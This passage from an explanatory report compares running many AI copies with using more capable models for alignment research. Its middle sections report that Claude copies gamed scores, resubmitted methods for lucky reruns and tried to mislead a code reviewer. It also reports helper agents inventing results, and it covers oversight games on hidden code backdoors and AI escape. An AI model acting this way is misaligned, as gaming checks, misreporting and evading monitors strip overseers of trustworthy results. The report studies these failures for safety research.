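where $p_i$ is the share of copies working on family *i*. An entropy of *H* bits is equivalent to $2^H$ families in equal use. If all nine copies work on the same family, the entropy is zero, and if each works on a different one, it is about 3.2 bits. The directed team kept most of its variety, while the undirected team quickly lost it.

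Giving each copy a vague suggestion was enough to keep them working in different directions. But Claude could not easily provide this variety itself. When the researchers had it write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was also heavily skewed towards a few approaches, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this.

There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck. If the result holds, a developer who adds copies without keeping them apart will get much less for the money.

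### How the copies gamed the score

The copies also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so one copy had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. In coding, a copy could run the program it was supposed to judge and see whether it worked. Others retrained a model from many random starting points and kept whichever one happened to score highest, or worked out hidden answers from small changes in the score.

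The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and the copies found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a more practical limit, the copies budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

Because the copies could check their score as often as they liked, they could train against it, and 0.97 is probably too high. The transfer results are better evidence, because the copies had not worked on those datasets when they developed the methods. Even a test on unfamiliar questions can miss a shortcut that also works on them, as happened in mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing promising ideas on entirely new datasets.

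### Five copies for each of ten failures

The August experiment made several of these tricks harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never showed them the test questions. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

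Four instances of a smaller Claude model began each run by reading the literature and writing a survey of methods, with instructions for reproducing them. The five copies then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. On each attempt, a copy read the survey and the team's leaderboard, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the result for the others to read.

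The overall score for each failure was the geometric mean of a method's results on three to five public benchmarks. Each result was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed. The geometric mean penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%.

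Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues also ran a team with just one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related held-out benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

With the full set of benchmarks, the leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a test that the copies had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost all of the automated audits, run with a tool called Petri.

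Some improvements were modest in the Petri audits, where scores run from 1 to 10 and lower is safer. On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the audit score fell only from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.7 for the method the researchers selected. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well, scoring 5.4. On prompt injection, a method from the middle of the leaderboard improved the score by 6.2 points, and the winner improved it by only another 0.4.

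If this pattern holds generally, much of a team's later work improves the benchmark score without making the model noticeably safer, and extra copies would mostly add more work of this kind. The researchers tested only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether the pattern holds generally. Another explanation is that the small models were already close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

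All ten models trained with these methods also did worse on a test of following instructions, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. The automatic check let these losses through because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that the reported methods preserve general ability, while the paper says they "largely" preserve it.

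### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal for one of seven failures. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while a team of copies tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours the copies. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the general ability check and scored above zero, so the copies had very little to beat. The researchers themselves do not treat this as a direct comparison.

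Cost is easier to compare. Each copy used about $4 of model time an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five copies working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting GPUs, which is less than the $1,200 for one eight-hour proposal. At $150 an hour, the two people in the April experiment would have cost about $16,800 for seven eight-hour days, close to the $18,000 total for the nine copies.

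### Keeping 1,601 methods readable

The August teams proposed 1,601 methods, far too many for people to rerun, so Chen and colleagues required a short paper for each one before training began. The copy had to explain why the failure occurs and why its method should help, cite at least five earlier works, and give the training objective, data and settings. The system then locked the paper so that the copy could not change its explanation to fit the results.

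Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and approved it only if it followed the rules. A copy could not write the training answers itself, take them from a larger model or use any benchmark data. A separate reviewer compared the code with the paper and rejected methods whose descriptions were wrong or left out something needed to repeat the work. If the copy edited the code afterwards, it had to get approval again.

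Reading every paper would still take about 400 hours at 15 minutes each. But people can use the score to decide which papers to read first, and they can rely on a locked paper for an account of what the copy set out to do. The automated review is less reassuring because the reviewer is another copy of the same model.

After the runs, the researchers used another monitor to search the copies' work and private reasoning for cheating, and had Claude Opus 4.8 confirm each suspicious case. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the copy resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. In ten, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases fell into more than one group.

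Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Chen and colleagues also say that their copies were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The copies' methods were still understandable, though they became more complicated during each August run. In April, complexity rose, then levelled off while the score kept improving. Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward only the final score, and suggest also training the copies to make their work readable.

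### What the experiments reveal about number and ability

Neither Anthropic study varies the number of copies while keeping everything else the same. In the closest test, from August, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and had the team work on sycophancy again.

| System | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
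| No internet or literature survey | 20.7% |
| Literature survey but no internet | 29.4% |

Without the forum, the five copies search separately, so the drop from 23.3% to 17.1% suggests that sharing results helps. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same system differed by more than the gaps in the table. Removing internet access even appeared to improve the result.

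A related experiment gives clearer evidence of the limits of extra attempts. The researchers let one team use any data it liked but only the most basic kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team proposed more methods than any other, but that did not make up for the restriction. It finished last, closing 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for a team without restrictions. There was again only one run of each kind, but the difference is large.

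Chen and colleagues also ran two teams of 12 copies for a week on larger models and asked each team to fix all the failures at once. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, progress continued until the last day. Both runs also produced submissions with much higher scores, but the checks rejected them, mostly because the models had started to refuse harmless requests. These teams differed from the five-copy teams in too many other ways to show what the extra copies contributed.

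One other experiment changed the strength of the researcher. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and brought the early model's alignment score in the Petri audits to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

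This is a small example of one generation helping to align the next. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early model had already received some alignment training, so not all of the 65% is due to Sonnet 5. The experiment also measured only the ten failures it was meant to fix. Nobody gave the same job to a stronger researcher or to a larger team, so the result does not show whether either would have done better.

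Neither study compared many copies of a model with a stronger model at equal cost. Outside alignment, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and found that teams of a small model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks for the same money.

### Why variety helped in April but not in August

In April, the team with different starting directions did much better. In August, Chen and colleagues concluded that the breadth of a team's ideas did not correlate with its performance. When they again sorted the methods into families, variety stayed roughly flat or declined slightly during a run while the score kept rising.

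This is weak evidence against variety. The teams' score is their best result so far, which can never fall, so it would rise in any successful run whether or not their ideas became less varied. The teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before many of them had settled on one approach. This could suggest that variety helped, but early gains are usually the easiest, so the timing does not show that variety caused them.

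A more direct test used teams working on jailbreaks. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one shared by all five copies, and seven with a different one for each copy. The teams with five ideas started with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for teams sharing one idea, which is equivalent to using 3.7 families equally rather than 2.8.

The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team had around 0.4 bits, as a team would if 92% of its methods came from one family and the rest from another. Their scores were too close to tell apart, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

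| | April | August test on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in each team | Nine | Five |
| Different starting points | Vague directions | Detailed proposals from researchers |
| Did the variety last? | Yes | No, it was gone within about 20 methods |
| Teams of each kind | One | Seven |
| Effect on the score | Large improvement | None detected |

The August test therefore shows that different starting ideas may not keep the copies' work different for long. It provides little evidence about what would have happened if their work had stayed different. It was better designed than the April test, with seven teams of each kind, and some of the improvement in April may have been chance.

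The problems also differed. The August copies began with a survey of methods that other researchers had found useful, and the teams often adopted the dominant one. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. It is sensible to settle quickly on an approach that works, but in April the best published method had reached only 0.23, so those copies had more reason to try other approaches.

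How specific the directions are may matter too. In August, a copy given a human proposal had to implement it faithfully before trying anything else, whereas the April directions left the details open. Wen and colleagues had already found during development that choosing specific ideas in advance worked badly, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice.

Variety is probably most valuable while nobody knows which approach will work. Once the leaderboard shows a good one, several copies can usefully refine it. To test this, someone would have to run many teams on the same problem and make some of them explore different approaches throughout.

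### Whether volume can replace research taste

Researchers often say that AI systems lack taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might compensate for this. If experiments are cheap enough, a team of copies could find by brute force the ideas that a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen, and might succeed in directions that the researcher would have given up on.

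Wen and colleagues go further and question whether taste is needed at all when only the final result counts. An elegant method can easily do worse than a simple one, and researchers can tell from the score which is better. The August results give this some support. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the copies chose their own direction. But both groups had read the same survey of human research, so even the copies without a human idea could draw on plenty of human judgement.

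People also used their taste to set up the experiments. They picked problems with a clear score, built the tests and, in April, provided the starting directions. As in the best-of-*N* calculation, having many ideas helps only if something can recognise the good ones. Anthropic accepts this, and expects the main obstacle in alignment research to shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

Asking for unusual ideas is also only a partial solution. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so the judge's novelty ratings were an unreliable guide to which methods would do well in the audits.

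### Research questions without a score

The same model that did well in August did badly on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was whether a model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate.

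For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit, and it could start other agents to help. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for their own papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, took a poor result as proof that the idea was wrong, and moved on to something less ambitious.

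One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. One reviewer called this conclusion a huge leap from a few unsuccessful attempts. Neither agent started over with a new approach, although both could have.

The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism many times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by adding qualifications to their claims. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

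Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation, an encouraging contrast with the Anthropic experiments. The agents also abandoned their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses. Earlier trials of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing, but the same underlying mistakes.

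Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's organisers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The organisers also had to extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite, so the final papers were, if anything, better than the agents' unaided work.

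It is unclear whether more copies would have helped. The two Opus 4.8 agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues think more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults. A team of agents with different starting directions, as in April, might have continued to pursue more of the early hypotheses. But nobody tried this, and without a score the team would have needed a reviewer that could tell which failures were worth following up.

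## Experiments that vary the number of agents or their ability

Anthropic's two studies left open whether a larger team or a better model would have achieved more. Researchers have separated the effects of team size and model ability more carefully in mathematics, programming and office work. Others have measured how well one model can oversee a more capable one, and how often different models make the same mistake.

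### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and over half were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A separate program then checked the proof, so no person had to read the failures.

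GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. The difference in general ability was small. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.1 scores 164 and Sol scores 162. Sol costs about half as much per token as Astra, so it could do about twice as much thinking for the same money.

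Two successes are very few. If Astra and Sol were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. But Astra solved the same two problems every time it tried them again, so its success was not luck. The other four models made a total of eight attempts at these two problems and failed each time. Eight failures in a row would happen only once in 256 times if each attempt had an even chance of success, but 43% of the time if each had a one in ten chance.

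Horizontal scaling could therefore still help. If each copy of Sol had a one in ten chance of solving one of these problems, 20 copies would have an 88% chance of solving it at least once, for a total of $6,000. Adamczewski and Bloom report repeated attempts only for Astra, so their results cannot rule this out.

Astra's additional attempts had larger budgets and sometimes different software, so Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating them as a benchmark score. Astra solved five conjectures across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

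| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so longer attempts may have mattered as much as repeated ones. One of the three was solved in the original run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at Sol's rates and let it spend about $550 on each attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded any solution that had really cost more than $300, which removed the disproof of No. 1. This correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work for a budget that was too large.

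The 172 failures suggest that many of the other problems were far harder for Astra. If each of these attempts had the same chance of success, and that chance was above 1.7%, at least one would very probably have succeeded. The results are consistent with both a 1% chance and a one in 10,000 chance. At $300 an attempt, a solution would cost an average of $30,000 in the first case and $3 million in the second.

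Some of these problems have since been solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. At least five of the 17 must be among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. Epoch names the model only for its own solutions, so the list does not show whether the new solutions came from a better model or from more attempts.

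Astra sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of No. 74, and three among its four proofs of No. 126. The two disproofs of No. 1 were essentially the same. Copies of one model can therefore produce some variety of arguments even when given the same instructions, at least on problems they find fairly easy.

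These results carry over best to alignment questions that someone can state formally. For most other questions, no program exists that will pick two sound answers out of 68 attempts.

### Finding the right attempt

In an earlier test, reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. Counting a problem as solved if either run got it right raises the score from 13% to 17%.

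Epoch could count all eight problems because it had the answers. Someone without them would have to choose between the two runs' answers wherever the runs disagreed. Choosing by coin toss would get them the four problems that both runs solved and, on average, two of the other four, for a total of six, the same as a single run.

A judge can do better than a coin, but on hard problems even a fairly good judge may accept more bad work than good. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that a judge accepts a share *s* of the sound attempts and a share *f* of the unsound ones. The share of accepted attempts that are sound is

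$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

If *p* is 1%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, this comes to about 15%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge would accept nine sound ones and about 50 unsound ones. The number of copies does not appear in the formula. Ten times as many copies would produce ten times as many sound results, but the developer would be no better at telling them from the unsound ones.

A more capable model raises *p*. If *p* rises to 10%, two-thirds of accepted attempts are sound, provided that the better model's mistakes are no harder to spot. Keeping the original model and reducing *f* to 0.1% instead raises the share to 90%. Lean reduces *f* almost to zero, which is why even a rare success was useful in the Erdős runs.

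### Faster training code and better research decisions

Anthropic tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

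This is a large gain from vertical scaling in less than a year, on a task with a clear measure of success. Ability alone may not explain the whole gain if the models had different amounts of time and computing, because a model that works for longer can test more changes.

The figures are also averages, so the best of many Opus 4 attempts would have sped up the code more than threefold. A 52-fold speedup is almost six doublings, whereas Opus 4's threefold speedup is about one and a half. Copies that worked separately would probably find many of the same early improvements. Because improvements to code can build on one another, a team that shared its best code, as Anthropic's teams of AARs did, might get much further, but Anthropic's averages do not show how far.

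Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

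Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor decision, so a score above 50% does not show that the model is better than they are. Each percentage also has a margin of error of more than eight points. The improvement is still relevant to alignment, where choosing the next experiment is often harder than running it. However, the judge was also a Claude model and may have shared the newer model's preferences. It would be useful to know whether the best of many suggestions from Opus 4.5, as chosen by a judge, could have matched a single suggestion from Mythos Preview.

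### Sharing one budget among several agents

The most systematic test of agent teams varied both the model and the way the agents worked together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
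- In a centralized team, one agent assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the problem with one another until they agree.
- In a hybrid team, there is a leader, but the other agents can also talk among themselves.

The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and team. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning, so each member of a team could do less thinking than an agent working alone. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a fixed budget among agents improves results. A developer who adds copies normally spends more, and could get better results than these.

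| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. That task is naturally easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third looks at the effect on their operations. A single agent has to do these one at a time and tends not to search widely enough.

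In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the materials in place and crafts it. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

Dividing the budget lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and types of team. In alignment research, testing ten training methods divides as easily as financial analysis, but following up a surprising result is more like building the wall.

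#### The effect of ability

More capable models generally performed better, with or without a team. In Kim and colleagues' regression, a model one standard deviation above average on an index of general ability succeeded about 13 percentage points more often. A similar increase in the number of agents added only four points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison favours vertical scaling, although the teams had at most four agents and the evidence for the effect of ability weakened under stricter statistical tests.

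The regression also suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent is good enough. In standardized units, the effect of more agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where *P* is the success rate of a single agent. The effect reaches zero when *P* is about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. Kim and colleagues recommend this as a threshold for deciding whether to use a team.

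The threshold is very uncertain. The 0.040 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, which would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above it. The second term is also no longer statistically significant after allowing for the similarity of results on the same task. Even in the table above, a decentralized team helped with office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and no team helped much with command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded 34% of the time. Whether a task can be divided among agents seems to explain more of these results than how good a single agent is.

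#### The size and composition of a team

Kim and colleagues also tried up to nine agents with two Google models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker model, performance peaked at seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a higher level, but its decentralized teams peaked earlier and its centralized teams gained little beyond five agents. Larger teams were limited partly because communication soon left each agent little of the fixed budget for its own work. The number of turns in which an agent thinks and replies grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns.

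This overhead would be far lower if copies mostly worked alone and posted their results for others to read, as they did at Anthropic. Few plans require a thousand copies that all talk to one another, which a laboratory could not run.

On the web research task, centralized teams with capable workers and a weak leader did better than those with a capable leader and weak workers, in all three families of models. If the same is true of alignment research, having one capable model direct many weaker ones, which a developer might do to save money, would be a poor substitute for having the capable model do the work.

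*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit when agents built applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens each agent used was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. This measures token use and not success, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if it produced better software.

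### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues found that, by one measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. They used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, so the first figure does not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes.

The effect on final results was far smaller. Across the six tasks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, a centralized team 53.7%, and an independent team 63.0%, about 1.2 times as often as a single agent.

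Checking still seems to help with some kinds of mistake. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents forgot or ignored something they had already established. In centralized teams, where the leader compared the agents' reports, the rate fell to 8%. Independent teams showed no improvement, because no agent read the reports before the program joined them. In hybrid teams, misunderstandings between agents caused new errors in 12% of cases.

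The poor results of independent teams suggest that it is risky to combine the output of many AARs into one safety assessment without anyone checking whether the parts fit together. They are not evidence against running many separate attempts and choosing the best, because these teams had no judge.

### Overseers and more capable opponents

If one model checks another's research, the difference in their abilities matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this by having models of different abilities play both roles in four games between an overseer (the Guard) and an opponent that tries to defeat it (the Houdini).

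The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Each model had a separate rating for each of the two roles. Sides with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Each model's general ability rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. If two models' general ratings differ by 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

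For each game, Engels and colleagues estimated how much skill in each role rose with general ability. They expected three stages: a model too weak to play gains nothing from being slightly better, a competent one improves steadily, and one that already plays perfectly cannot improve. They confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game, then used the fitted lines to estimate how well a Guard would do against a Houdini 400 points more capable.

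| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from greater ability | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guard | 9.4% |

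Debate's figure is much higher than the others because a judge that guesses is right half the time. The Guard therefore failed in all four games at a 400-point gap. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, and Debate levels off at about 50%.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis did hardly any better than weak ones, while more capable Guards did better. The gap in ability hurts oversight in these games mainly because the Guard is weak, so developers could benefit from improving their overseers even if the models they oversee are improving too.

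Backdoor Code is closer to checking research. To win, the Houdini must write a program that passes the usual tests, gives a wrong answer on one chosen input and does not look suspicious to the Guard. More capable Houdinis won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were no harder to detect. This is reassuring for reviewers, although the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

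#### Small steps and large steps

Engels and colleagues also considered a series of models in which each oversees the next, as successive generations do in published plans. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The percentages in the table were already calculated with the best number of steps for each game.

A simplified version of their formula shows when smaller steps help. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles, and that the Guard has an advantage of *A* points over an equally capable Houdini. If *n* equal steps cover a total gap of *D*, the chance of success is

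$$\left[\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}}\right]^n.$$

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Small steps help only if checking is easier than deceiving at equal ability. Even then, eight steps are worse than four, because each step is another chance to fail. When neither side has an advantage, every extra step makes the outcome worse. So whether to scale vertically in small or large steps depends on whether researchers can find ways of checking that favour the overseer.

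These results support using models that are not much more capable than their overseers, which is one reason to run many copies of a human-level model. But the Guards were AI models, and each game involved minutes of argument or a single program, not months of research. The Houdinis also acted as opponents only because they were told to. An honest AAR would be easier to check, while a model that was really scheming might be better at deception than one following instructions to deceive.

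The experiment provides little evidence about whether many weak overseers could replace a capable one. Mafia was the only game with several Guards, five villagers who shared what they noticed and voted together. At a 400-point gap, they still won less than one game in seven. Engels and colleagues did not vary the number of villagers, so the experiment doesn't show whether 50 would have done better.

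### Whether different models make different mistakes

Several overseers are most useful if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the mistakes of models from different developers differ. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

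When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts about 74% agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The effect was smaller on the Hugging Face data, at about five percentage points. In that data, sharing an architecture raised agreement by nearly eight points and coming from the same company raised it by nearly seven, so choosing models from different families did reduce agreement.

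*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity uses the probability each model gives to every answer, not just the model's top answer.

Part of the explanation may be that weak models get easy questions wrong in many different ways, while strong models fail mainly on questions that have one tempting wrong answer or an incorrect answer key. The finding is still a problem for a developer who wants one capable model to check another, because these are the errors that remain after the obvious ones are gone.

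It can also be hard to tell which models are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who used both as reviewers could have gained little from the second.

#### What this means for agreement and for AI judges

A third dataset gives a rough value for the correlation in the formula for averaging many opinions. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared their ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. At that level, averaging more models would never be worth more than about one and a half independent opinions.

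The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers treated the human ratings as correct. Whenever a person gave an odd rating, all the models appeared to make the same mistake. However, these were different models. Copies of a single model would presumably have even more in common, but neither study measured that.

Shared errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly and are both wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, one in six of their agreements is wrong. If each chose at random among three wrong answers, it would be one in ten. A developer who selected research results because several models agreed would accept more errors than the models' individual accuracy suggests.

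Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underestimated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

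An AI judge therefore causes problems for both kinds of scaling. It will tend to accept errors that copies of its own model share with it, and to mark down correct results from a more capable researcher. The second mistake may be less dangerous, but it could lead a developer to discard the results that justified using a better model.

There are many more ways to be wrong in research than on multiple-choice questions, so models have more room to differ. But nobody has measured how correlated their errors are on the fuzzy judgements that matter most for safety.

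### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | What it varied | What it held fixed | Route it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run | Model | Problems, software, one attempt, $300 budget | Vertical |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | Number and length of attempts, some software | Model and problems | Horizontal, but only for a few problems |
| GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Number of runs, some software | Model and problems | Horizontal, if someone can recognise the right answer |
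| Anthropic's training-code task | Model | Starting code and correctness checks | Vertical |
| Anthropic's test of research decisions | Model | The 129 decisions | Vertical |
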